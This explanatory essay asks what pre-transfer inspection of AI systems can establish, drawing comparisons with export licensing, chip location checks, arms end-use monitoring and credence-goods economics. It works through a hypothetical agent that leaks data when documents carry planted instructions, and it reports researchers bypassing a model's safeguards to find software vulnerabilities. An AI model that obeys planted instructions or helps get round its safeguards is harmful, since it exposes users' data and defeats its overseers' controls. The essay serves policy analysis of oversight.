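# What inspecting an AI system at the point of sale can and cannot tell you about later use

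## What does it mean to inspect an AI system at the point of sale?

Inspection at the point of sale means checking a product, and often its buyer, before the product changes hands. Governments do this when they license exports of weapons and sensitive technology, and AI companies do something similar when they test a new model before releasing it. The inspector wants assurance about what will happen later but can examine only what exists before the sale. Inspecting at this point is appealing for AI because the supplier still controls the system and can refuse to hand it over. It is less clear how much the inspection can settle, because much of what makes an AI system safe or dangerous depends on what people do with it afterwards.

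Suppose a government ministry buys an AI agent to summarise tenders, sort letters from the public and maintain the old software that handles the ministry's payments. The supplier can either run the agent on its own machines and give staff access over a network (a hosted service), or hand over a set of files for the ministry to run on its own servers.

The ministry is invented, but governments do make such purchases. India's Defence Ministry has a five-year pact with the AI company Sarvam, which will build and deploy applications for the armed forces' operations, training and decision support (Deccan Chronicle, *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates has enlisted 17 AI partners to transform half of its government operations within two years (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). In Britain, two firms have won the first contracts under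 a £180 million AI procurement scheme that lets companies keep their intellectual property (Wraight, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, 2026), so the buyer uses software that the supplier still owns.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. Most models today learn from data instead of following rules written by hand. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which represent the strength of the connections inside the model and largely determine its output. The files in the ministry's second option consist mainly of these weights. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, to suit a model to a task or to make it more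 useful in general. It changes the weights or adds to them, so a fine-tuned model is, strictly speaking, a different object from the original.

A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a model joined to tools, such as a web browser or a memory, by extra software that lets it plan and carry out steps towards a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) singles out one way agents differ from earlier generative models, which is that they can act and directly affect the systems they connect to. The ministry's agent can therefore do more harm than a bad summary would, because it can delete a file or send an email if its tools allow it.

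If the supplier hands over the model's files, an inspector on the day of delivery can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and compare it with the supplier's record. She can also run the model on a few hundred sample letters, see which tools the installation plan connects, read the contract, and confirm that whoever signed it had the authority to sign. With a hosted service she can do most of this, but she never holds the weights and, without special technical evidence, has to trust that the service runs the model the supplier named. In either case, she cannot see which database an official will connect in April, or what a member of the public will write in a letter that the agent opens in June.

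Handover is the moment when a system, or access to it, passes from supplier to user. "Point of sale", in the broad sense, covers handover through sales, exports and public releases. A pre-transfer check is any inspection, licence review or test completed before handover. Post-delivery monitoring is any observation of the system, its holder or its use after handover, whether continuous or through occasional visits.

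A buyer may receive a system before first using it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, count the "post-deployment" period as starting when a system goes into at least partial working operation. If the ministry receives the files in January and switches the agent on in March, there is no use to monitor in between, though somebody could already copy the files.

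### Three fields with the same difficulty

Under export licensing, a company needs its government's permission to send certain goods abroad. Officials look at what the goods are, who is buying them and what the buyer intends to do with them. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025), a brief on controls over conventional weapons, defines the end user as the ultimate recipient of a transfer and the end use as the ultimate application of the item. It also distinguishes two checks on the buyer's paperwork. Authentication establishes that nobody forged the document or tampered with it. Verification assesses whether its contents are accurate and the stated end use is credible, since even an authentic document can contain false statements.

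Arms end-use monitoring begins after the weapons arrive. Officials from the exporting state use visits or records to check that the buyer still holds the weapons and is following the terms of the transfer. Good-practice guidelines treat these checks as optional, or as something to consider for sensitive cases, though Domit and colleagues report that more exporting states now write them into their agreements.

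A pre-release evaluation tests an AI model's capabilities, safeguards or behaviour before the developer releases it. Testers may give the model questions with known answers, give it a task and a set of tools, or try prompts meant to get around its safeguards. Often they have no particular buyer in mind, and the same results have to serve everyone who later uses the model. Rao and colleagues call such evaluations valuable but point out that they mostly take place in controlled environments, which cannot account for the dynamics of real use.

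### Facts about the item, the recipient and the use

Passing inspection means something quite different in licensing than in AI testing, because licensing officers spend much of their effort on the buyer, while AI testers spend most of theirs on the model. It helps to group an inspector's possible questions by subject.

Facts about the item concern what the model is and can do, such as which weights it has, whether it writes working code, and whether it refuses to write malware. These facts exist on the day of delivery, even if they are hard to find out. For example, a model may be able to find security holes even if no tester manages to get it to do so.

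Facts about the recipient concern who the buyer is and what the buyer has promised. These also exist at handover, though the paperwork can be too coarse to show them. Domit and colleagues describe certificates for arms transfers that later went astray, on which the end user was listed simply as "government", with no ministry or agency. A contract that names only "the ministry" leaves a similar gap, since a ministry is thousands of people in dozens of offices. The brief uses "assurance" for an importer's promise to limit the use of the goods or to rule out certain uses. Research on diverted weapons has repeatedly shown that an official stamp and a signed assurance are not enough, because buyers break their commitments through negligence, ignorance or wilful disregard. An inspector who reads that the ministry will use its agent only for administrative work learns that the ministry has promised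 this, but on the day of delivery she cannot check whether it will keep the promise.

Facts about use concern what somebody does with the system, with which tools and to whom. These facts do not exist yet at handover, because the officials have not made their choices and the public has not written its letters. If the system is an agent, it will also choose many of the steps itself, in response to documents that nobody has sent yet. Rao and colleagues note that AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, so a system can behave differently even under identical conditions. The inspector can therefore only forecast use, however closely she examines the system.

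Let *b(x)* be the chance that the agent does something harmful when it receives an input of kind *x*, and let *q(x)* be the share of its inputs that are of that kind. The overall rate of harm is the sum of *q(x)* × *b(x)* over all kinds of input. As long as the model, its tools and its settings stay fixed, *b(x)* is a property of the agent that a tester can estimate by feeding in inputs of kind *x*, but *q(x)* depends on how the agent is used.

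In a hypothetical example, the agent leaks data from one in ten documents that contain hidden instructions planted by an attacker, and never otherwise. If one document in a thousand contains such instructions, the agent leaks once in 10,000 documents. If the same agent is moved to an office that handles submissions from anyone on the internet, where one document in fifty contains them, it leaks once in 500. The leak rate is twenty times higher, although the model hasn't changed. If the office also connects a new tool, *b(x)* changes too, and the tester's estimate no longer describes the system in use.

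The ministry's plans on the day of delivery help an inspector forecast how it will use the system, since most buyers do roughly what they said they would. Licensing would be pointless if plans carried no information. But a plan is a fact about the recipient, who may not follow it. The system's design supports firmer conclusions. If the supplier delivers an agent with no means of sending email, the inspector can confirm that it will send none as long as the design stays the same. The supplier can keep the design the same if it hosts the system. If the files are on the ministry's own servers, a competent programmer there could add an email tool in an afternoon.

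### What a buyer can judge, and when

Economists draw a related distinction based on when a buyer can tell whether a product is good. In 1970, Phillip Nelson separated search qualities, which a buyer can judge before purchase, from experience qualities, which show only afterwards. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which the buyer may be unable to judge even after purchase. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give the standard examples of clothes for search qualities and wine for experience qualities. The usual examples for credence qualities are medical treatment and car repairs.

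The ministry's agent has qualities of all three kinds. Its ability to read scanned forms in the country's official languages is a search quality, because half an hour of testing on a stack of forms will show whether it can. How often its code breaks the ministry's payment software is an experience quality, since nobody knows until the agent has worked on that software for some weeks. Whether its summary of a 400-page tender left out an important clause is a credence quality, because the summary reads well either way. To find the omission, an official would have to read all 400 pages, which is the work the ministry bought the agent to avoid.

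Credence qualities are hard to check by monitoring as well as by inspection, so staff can see every summary and notice nothing wrong. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that the customer's worry lasts even after the repair is done and the bill paid. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, explain that the customer can usually tell whether the service solved the problem, but not whether all of it was necessary. They cite a study from the Swiss canton of Ticino in which the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did. That fits the idea that patients who can judge the advice get less unnecessary surgery, though doctors' families may differ in other ways.

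According to Darby and Karni, the trouble arises because the expert knows more than the customer and because it is cheaper for one party to both diagnose the problem and fix it. An AI company that tests and sells its own model is in a similar position. It knows the model best and can test it most cheaply, but it also has a reason to want a favorable result.

A quality can move from one category to another, however. *Online Reviews of Credence Goods* (2014) separates the categories by the time and cost a buyer needs to evaluate a quality, and a buyer can decide to spend more. If the ministry pays two clerks to reread every twentieth tender in full, it can learn the rate of omissions from experience.

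### Hidden information and hidden action

The inspector's problem depends on who knows what and who has reason to hide it, as well as on timing. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) studied relations in which one party, the principal, depends on the choices of another, the agent, and the two have unequal information. (An agent here is a person or an organisation, not an AI agent.) Arrow distinguished hidden information, which insurers called adverse selection, from hidden action, which they called moral hazard. He thought the insurers' terms applied only to special cases.

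Hidden information is something the agent has observed and the principal has not. People who buy life insurance often know more about their chances of dying young than the company does. If the company charges everyone the same premium, people at high risk buy more cover and people at low risk buy less. The natural response is to screen customers before the sale. The company can ask questions and require a medical examination, or it can offer lower premiums to customers who accept a larger deductible, so that customers sort themselves by their choices.

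When the ministry buys its agent, the supplier knows how the model did in unpublished tests, and the ministry knows how it intends to use the system. Tests and document checks before handover are meant to uncover this kind of hidden information. Offering buyers a choice of terms might also help a little. A supplier could sell the hosted service with full activity logs at a low price and the model files at a high price, then note who insists on the files. This would be weak evidence of a buyer's intentions, since a defence ministry has legitimate reasons for keeping its documents off other people's machines.

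Hidden action is conduct that the principal cannot observe, and Arrow's typical case is effort. Fire insurance shows why timing matters. An insurer can inspect the wiring before selling a policy. The policy then makes the owner less careful, and may even create a motive for arson, so the carelessness that worries the insurer arises after the inspection and partly because of the sale. The ministry's officials may check the agent's code line by line in the first month and approve it with little scrutiny by the sixth. A supplier hosting the service could secretly start keeping copies of the documents that pass through it. A check before the transfer cannot detect either change, because neither has happened yet.

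Someone has to check what an AI system does after it is sold. Much of the theory that Arrow describes tries to avoid such checks by tying the agent's fee to results, as when a landlord takes a share of the crop because he cannot watch the tenant work. But someone must still observe the results after handover, and results are an imperfect guide to conduct. Arrow makes this a condition of the problem: the action affects the outcome without completely determining it, since otherwise the principal could infer the action from the outcome. If a confidential tender leaks from the ministry, the cause might be the AI agent, a careless clerk or an intruder. The auditors cannot tell which from the leak alone, so they will need a record of what the agent did.

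## What do export checks establish before and after shipment?

The United States checks some exports both before and after shipment and publishes how often it does so. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the system for dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. AI chips are a useful test case because anyone with the right equipment can measure what a chip can do, but hardly anyone can see how its owner uses it.

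### The steps before a licence

An American company that wants to sell servers full of AI chips to a data-centre operator abroad first has to classify them, which means working out whether they fall into a category on the government's control list. Control lists describe items by technical specifications, as SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains, and governments can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. One specification for AI chips is total processing performance, the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Exporters usually classify their own goods, so officials rely heavily on trust, but a false entry is risky because any engineer who obtains one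 of the chips can expose it.

The company then checks the names of the buyer, the end user and any middlemen against government lists, above all the Entity List of organisations that need a special licence to receive controlled goods. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the bureau added 142 names to that list in 2025, and in the last three quarters of the year it granted only 16 new licences for companies on it. A clean result shows that the names on the application are not on the lists, but the named buyer may not be the real one, since a listed company can have a friend register a new firm. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) recommends software that searches corporate filings for hidden owners. Avellar thinks it works well for screening buyers before export but not for monitoring them afterwards.

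The buyer also states what it will use the servers for. This statement can be false even if the document is authentic, as with the arms certificates that Domit and colleagues describe. An exporter can check whether the stated use is plausible, and Avellar suggests comparing it with public records of the buyer's line of business. An order for 2,000 AI servers from a furniture importer, for example, warrants further questions. The comparison is much less useful when a real data-centre company declares an ordinary use and later rents the servers to someone it didn't mention.

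If officials have doubts about the buyer, the bureau can carry out a pre-license check, normally by visiting the site. The officer can see whether the address is a data centre, whether the staff know about the order, and whether the building has enough power. The servers are still in the United States at this point, so the officer can learn about the recipient but not about how the servers will be used.

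An export licence can carry conditions, such as a ban on resale or a limit on who may use the machines. These conditions make certain conduct punishable later and give a visiting officer something definite to look for, but the government learns nothing new from them when it grants the licence.

### Visits after delivery

A post-shipment verification is a visit to the buyer after the goods have arrived. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), a May report on exports that might reach Russia or Belarus, describes how the bureau conducts its end-use checks. An analyst searches shipping records, licences and intelligence for risky transactions and proposes some for checking. The analyst then notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer arranges the visit, collects evidence at the site and recommends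 a rating, which the analyst records and a supervisor approves.

A favorable rating means the buyer's use of the item fully complies with the licence and the regulations. An unfavorable rating means the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user or place. The officer recommends "unverified" if they could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or nobody could find the goods.

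The favorable rating covers more than a visit can establish. An officer can count servers, read serial numbers and ask to see customer records. But computation leaves no visible trace in a data centre, and a buyer who knows the date of the visit can make sure that nothing suspicious is running. The officer learns that the servers were in the right building that day and that the owner gave a believable account of the rest. This is still more than any check before shipment can show, because the officer can inspect both the delivered goods and their user.

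The bureau does most of its checking after shipment. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries: 54 pre-license checks and 1,786 post-shipment verifications. It also processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025. The two periods don't quite match, but the figures imply that officers visited the buyer beforehand for fewer than one application in 500. Officials therefore decide nearly all licences on documents, databases and intelligence. Post-shipment visits can also reach controlled goods that did not need a licence.

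Few exports to China and Hong Kong are checked after shipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) reports 642 post-shipment verifications against 9.35 million exports over five fiscal years.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications | Exports per verification (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
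| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,600 |

The auditors say the bureau checked less than 1 percent of exports; the share is about 0.007 percent. Total exports include goods that nobody would think of inspecting, so the bureau must have checked a higher share of sensitive shipments.

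The auditors mainly criticized how the bureau handled checks it had already approved. They found 99 of the 642 still open in its case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million. For the other 76, analysts had missed the deadlines for submitting results (ten days if favorable, five otherwise). Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. The case system could not send reminders, so supervisors had to look up each check by hand, and senior officials learned of the backlog from the auditors.

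In 13 cases, analysts had not put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on the bureau's watch list, and in five they had not opened an investigative lead when they should have. Officials use the watch list to screen later licence applications. If a buyer is left off it for a year after a bad result, the next check before shipment is also weaker, because the buyer can apply again without being flagged. The bureau accepted the auditors' recommendations and acted on the 13 cases during the audit.

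### What 642 checks can find

Suppose that buyers divert one shipment in 1,000, which would come to about 9,350 diverted shipments to China and Hong Kong over the five years. Suppose also that officers choose 642 shipments at random, complete every check and always recognise diversion when they meet it. On average, they would find 0.64 diverted shipments (642 × 0.001). They would have about a 53% chance (0.999⁶⁴²) of finding none, even though buyers had diverted thousands.

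A 95% chance of catching even one diverted shipment would require about 3,000 random checks. A total of 642 clean results would be weak evidence of good behaviour. At the usual 95% confidence level, it would rule out only diversion rates above roughly one in 215, and at that rate more than 43,000 shipments would have gone to the wrong place.

Real checks are targeted, as they should be when an agency can inspect so few shipments, and targeting makes them much more likely to find diversion. If analysts can identify shipments with 50 times the average risk of diversion, one in 20 of those they choose will be diverted. Then 642 checks should find about 32 cases, and the chance of finding none is practically zero.

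Targeted checks cover only shipments that look suspicious, so their results don't show how common diversion is overall. If officers find 32 cases among 642 suspicious shipments, the rate among all shipments could be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, depending on how well analysts chose which ones to check. A fall in the number of cases found might mean that smuggling has declined or that smugglers have learned what looks suspicious.

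The May audit reports the results of 676 targeted checks, relating mainly to Russia or Belarus, that officers made in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Officers rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. They found signs of a violation in 5.6% of cases, but the figure would be 19.5% if every unverified case also involved a violation. That range is wide for shipments that officials had chosen to examine, and it comes mostly from visits that officers could not complete.

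It is hard to judge how well analysts chose their targets. Most of the analysts whom the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed gave no sign of using the bureau's targeting guide, and one had not heard of it. One analyst searched transactions from the past 12 months, another went back five years, and none carried out a risk assessment. They worked largely by hand, with spreadsheets and millions of lines of shipping data, and did not record how they chose their targets. With those records, a statistician could try to correct for the way analysts selected shipments and draw some conclusions about the ones they passed over.

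Random checks alongside the targeted ones would help show whether the targeting works. But at a diversion rate of one in 1,000, a useful random sample for China alone would take more visits than the bureau now makes worldwide in a year.

### What a laboratory can say about an AI chip

Sampling works much better on chips than on buyers. A factory makes thousands of chips to the same design, so a few from a batch are a good guide to the rest, but an inspector who finds one data-centre operator honest learns very little about the next.

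The US government relied on this when it reopened some chip sales to China. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to send chips such as the H200 to China with a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, introduced case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The exporter must first certify a series of facts and promises, and a licence is still not guaranteed.

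Some of these requirements protect American supply. For example, the exporter must show that the chips it sends to China and Macau will have no more than half the combined processing performance of those it has shipped to customers in the United States. Others require the recipient to have adequate security procedures and an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no financial stake in any party to the sale. It may test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip.

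The laboratory confirms that the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, connection speed to other chips and built-in memory are no higher than the application states. The specifications the rule lists for the laboratory all concern performance, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in its press release that testing would verify the product's "performance and security". Security in the rule means mainly the buyer's locks, guards and customer screening, which the exporter describes in writing and the laboratory never sees.

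All the information about the user also comes from statements. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use. It obtains a description of how the buyer screens its own customers and a list of any intended remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify, through the buyer if necessary, that the buyer won't give undisclosed users the weights of models trained on the chips unless the bureau agrees. The bureau says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

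A chip would get the same certificate from a laboratory test whether it was going to a hospital for protein research or to a weapons institute, because it does the same arithmetic for both. A visit after shipment may not reveal who is using the chips either, because customers can rent them remotely, even from another country. An officer could find every chip in its proper rack while a prohibited organisation was using them from another city.

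The laboratory's figures should stay accurate for years, since the hardware changes little, but the list of remote users is out of date as soon as the data centre signs a new customer.

### Following the chip

Prosecutors allege that chips have also been diverted in large quantities. In March 2026 they charged three people in New York with conspiring to unlawfully export $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China, through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. One of the accused, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which helped lead the investigation, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case to date. No court has yet established the allegations. If they are true, a laboratory test would not have helped, because the servers were genuine and the deception was about who would receive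 them. Screening is also weak against this kind of scheme when the middleman is not on a restricted-party list.

An officer could look for such servers in person. Avellar considers these site inspections effective but too costly and labour-intensive to be routine. A video tour is cheaper, but the buyer can stage it or fake the footage with AI. Measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a message is the cheapest of the three for frequent use.

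A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. The chip's hardware produces a cryptographic proof, called an attestation, that the reply came from that chip and not from another machine nearby. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Because the message has to go there and back, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres from the server for each millisecond of delay.

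If a chip licensed for a data centre in Malaysia answers a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of that server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up. Replies to several landmark servers narrow the area further. Because cables don't run in straight lines and equipment adds delay, the area is larger than an ideal measurement would give, and a chip that is where it should be can look suspiciously distant if its connection is poor.

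Delay measurements give exporters nearly continuous knowledge of where a chip is, which neither a licence nor an occasional visit can provide. But a chip can't respond while it sits in a crate or a warehouse, so Avellar notes that the method offers little visibility before installation, which is when a smuggler would want to move the chip. A missing response can still serve as a warning. Avellar proposes using delay measurements as the first check, followed by a video or site inspection when something looks wrong.

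The method also cannot detect remote use. If a Malaysian data centre rents its chips to a prohibited Chinese customer, every measurement will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. Location is even less informative for chips that the bureau has licensed for China, where the concern is which organisation has them and what it does with them.

Members of both houses of Congress introduced a Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would have made the Commerce Department require location verification on exported advanced chips within 180 days of enactment. In July 2026, Avellar still described location checks as something exporters could adopt voluntarily or the bureau could impose as a condition of export. Avellar also suggested that private auditors could do some of the work, but the government had no system for accrediting them. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act,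 deals with rented computing. It would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network, and the House passed it in January 2026 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

### When the export is a model

Export controls suit physical goods that cross a border once, on the way to a named buyer. An AI model may instead be a file that millions of people download. If the model is hosted, only questions and answers cross the border.

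The first problem for export checks is classification. SIPRI explains that software is generally controlled if a control list describes it or if it was specially designed or modified for a controlled item, such as a weapon. General-purpose models fit these criteria poorly because they are designed for almost any use. Software in the public domain is generally exempt, including much of what developers publish openly. Officials are also unlikely to see a file transfer, and may need digital forensics to prove that it happened. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, the Biden administration had created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

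Rozenshtein separates three things the government might try to control: the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model. The weights are the best fit for export controls, since they are a definite item that someone can copy. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling them would mostly affect the developer's foreign staff.

An official can't classify a model's outputs in advance, because an answer doesn't exist until somebody asks the question. The regulations cover technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the bureau does not count potential access to such outputs as a release.

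It is also unclear whether using a model over a network counts as an export. Export controls have traditionally not covered foreign use of American online software, which is why the House thought it needed a new law.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls on an AI model that Anthropic had released three days earlier in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)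 points out that the ban also shut out cyber defenders at international partners.

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies its likely basis as the Commerce Department's power to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had used such letters fairly often to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never so broadly. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws about transferring technology to cover the mere use of a model.

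The order depended on each user's nationality, which Anthropic had no reliable way to check in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. An exporter of servers has weeks to screen a short list of names, but the supplier of a hosted model may have millions of users and would have to screen each of them before answering their next question.

The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described the bypass as enabling a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it did name the models. The order worked more like a safety recall than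 the refusal of an export licence, because the dispute was over a weakness in the product rather than a shipment to the wrong person. The remedy was a new filter that, by Anthropic's own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

The department restored Mythos to some users first. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the department's letter, which removed the licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Export control could work in its usual way for Mythos because it had few enough users to list. Fable was for the general public, so its users could not be listed. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

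The episode affected other companies too. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and the government reportedly cleared a broad launch by 8 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, although an executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Conner also notes that the administration had not published its framework for frontier models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Chip exporters, by contrast, can read the conditions they have to meet.

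The government could act after a hosted model's release because the supplier still ran the machines. It could not have recalled $2.5 billion of servers in an evening. An open-weight model is similarly hard to take back, and it is easier to copy than a server. Khawam (2026) warns in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. Export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, an order on 12 June could have stopped further downloads from the company's own site, but not the use of copies people had already made.

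## What do arms inspectors learn after delivery?

A government that has delivered missiles to another country can't easily take them back. It has the buyer's promises and, in some cases, the right to send officials to see whether the buyer is keeping those promises. The United States has two main programmes for such checks. The State Department has run Blue Lantern since 1990, and it covers arms that American companies sell abroad under licence. The Defense Department runs Golden Sentry, which covers arms that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. The Commerce Department separately checks dual-use goods.

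Blue Lantern is small, with a staff of ten and an annual budget of nearly $2 million, according to *Post-shipment On-site Inspections* (Bromley, Héau and Maletta, 2022). It made 219 post-shipment checks in 2021, many of them remotely because of the pandemic. Its officers also check buyers before the department grants a licence, and again after licensing but before shipment.

Golden Sentry covers an item from the time ownership passes to the recipient until the recipient disposes of it. *End Use Monitoring*, a manual chapter from the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which runs the programme, sets out what recipients agree to. They must use the arms only for their intended purpose, get written American consent before passing them to anyone else, protect them about as well as US forces would, and let American officials observe their use. Without this last commitment, officials would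 have little way of checking the others.

### A quarterly look and a yearly count

Routine monitoring applies to everything the American government transfers, from trucks to helicopters. Embassy officials must check at least one item each quarter, and they do so in the course of other duties. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes one such check. Officials visiting a military base saw American helicopters undergoing maintenance and afterwards filled in a form recording no violation. In another case, an official noticed markings on some vehicles suggesting that the recipient had passed them to an unauthorised unit.

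Routine checks can catch something in plain view, but an embassy could meet the minimum with four observations a year, even in a country with thousands of American vehicles.

Enhanced monitoring is for items whose loss would do serious damage. DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026), a policy memo from May, gives the criteria for choosing them. An item can qualify because it contains technology that gives American forces an advantage, because it contains encryption equipment, or because it is easy to hide and useful to terrorists, as shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles are. These criteria all concern weapons or secrets reaching the wrong people, not what the rightful owner might do with a weapon.

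Before delivery, American inspectors normally examine the depot where the recipient plans to keep the weapons, and the weapons can't go there until the inspectors have certified it. The US armed services also send DSCA each weapon's serial number for its database. Once a year, an official visits the depot with a checklist, compares the serial numbers there with those in the database, and looks at the locks, fences and other protections. The recipient also has to report any missile it fires, because an inspector who finds one missing can't tell whether soldiers fired it or sold it.

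A visit shows the state of the depot on one day, but seals can provide evidence about the time before it. The seals are cables and labels whose supply American officials control, so a recipient who breaks one can't simply replace it. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken. If a seal is still intact after a year, he has good reason to think that nobody opened the container in that time. Physical seals suit weapons that stay in their boxes until a war, but not trucks that soldiers drive every day. Software has counterparts to these seals, such as digital fingerprints.

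Counting missiles shows whether any are missing because a missile can be in only one place. A thief who copies an AI model's files leaves the originals where they were, so an inspector who counted them would find nothing missing.

### Purpose, transfer and security

American law recognises three kinds of violation: using an item for something the agreement does not allow (a purpose violation), passing it to someone without permission (a transfer violation), and failing to protect it (a security violation). GAO illustrates each kind with hypothetical cases. The last column of the table adds what an inspector with a list of serial numbers would probably find.

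| Violation | GAO's example | Likely result of a yearly inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A country receives trucks for border security and uses them for crowd control at home | All the trucks are present |
| Purpose | A country receives surveillance drones and modifies them to carry weapons | The inspector sees the changes, if they are still there |
| Transfer | A country passes an armoured vehicle to a hostile state | One vehicle is missing |
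| Security | A country keeps weapons in a depot that falls short of American requirements | The inspector sees the faults in the depot |

Transfer and security violations usually leave a physical sign, such as an empty space or a missing lock, but purpose violations only sometimes do. If soldiers drive trucks supplied for border duty to a demonstration and back, the trucks look the same afterwards except for a slightly higher odometer reading.

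Guatemalan officials allegedly used Jeeps from the U.S. Defense Department to intimidate diplomats between August 2018 and October 2021, according to GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022). Inspectors could have accounted for every Jeep throughout that period, because the government could misuse the Jeeps while keeping all of them.

GAO concluded in 2022 that the Defense Department had not designed its monitoring programme, Golden Sentry, to identify when arms were used for unauthorised purposes. This was a serious gap because the law requires, as far as practicable, reasonable assurance about purpose as well as about transfer and security. GAO recommended that the department evaluate whether Golden Sentry provides that assurance and plan how to fix any shortcomings. In September 2024, department officials said they were working with the State Department on a study of the programme. A year later,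 GAO had reported no further progress.

In 2023 the State Department tried another way of learning about use, by setting up a process for handling reports that a recipient had harmed civilians with American weapons. Officials were supposed to consider whether the harm might also be a purpose violation. According to GAO's *Human Rights* (2025), the department received 617 reports between August 2023 and December 2024 and did not complete an investigation of any it found credible. It did not accept reports from outside the US government, although the United Nations and others had identified thousands of incidents in the Israel-Hamas war alone. In December 2025 the department told GAO that it had stopped using the process, partly for lack of resources. A month later it said it was still tracking incidents to inform its reviews of arms transfers.

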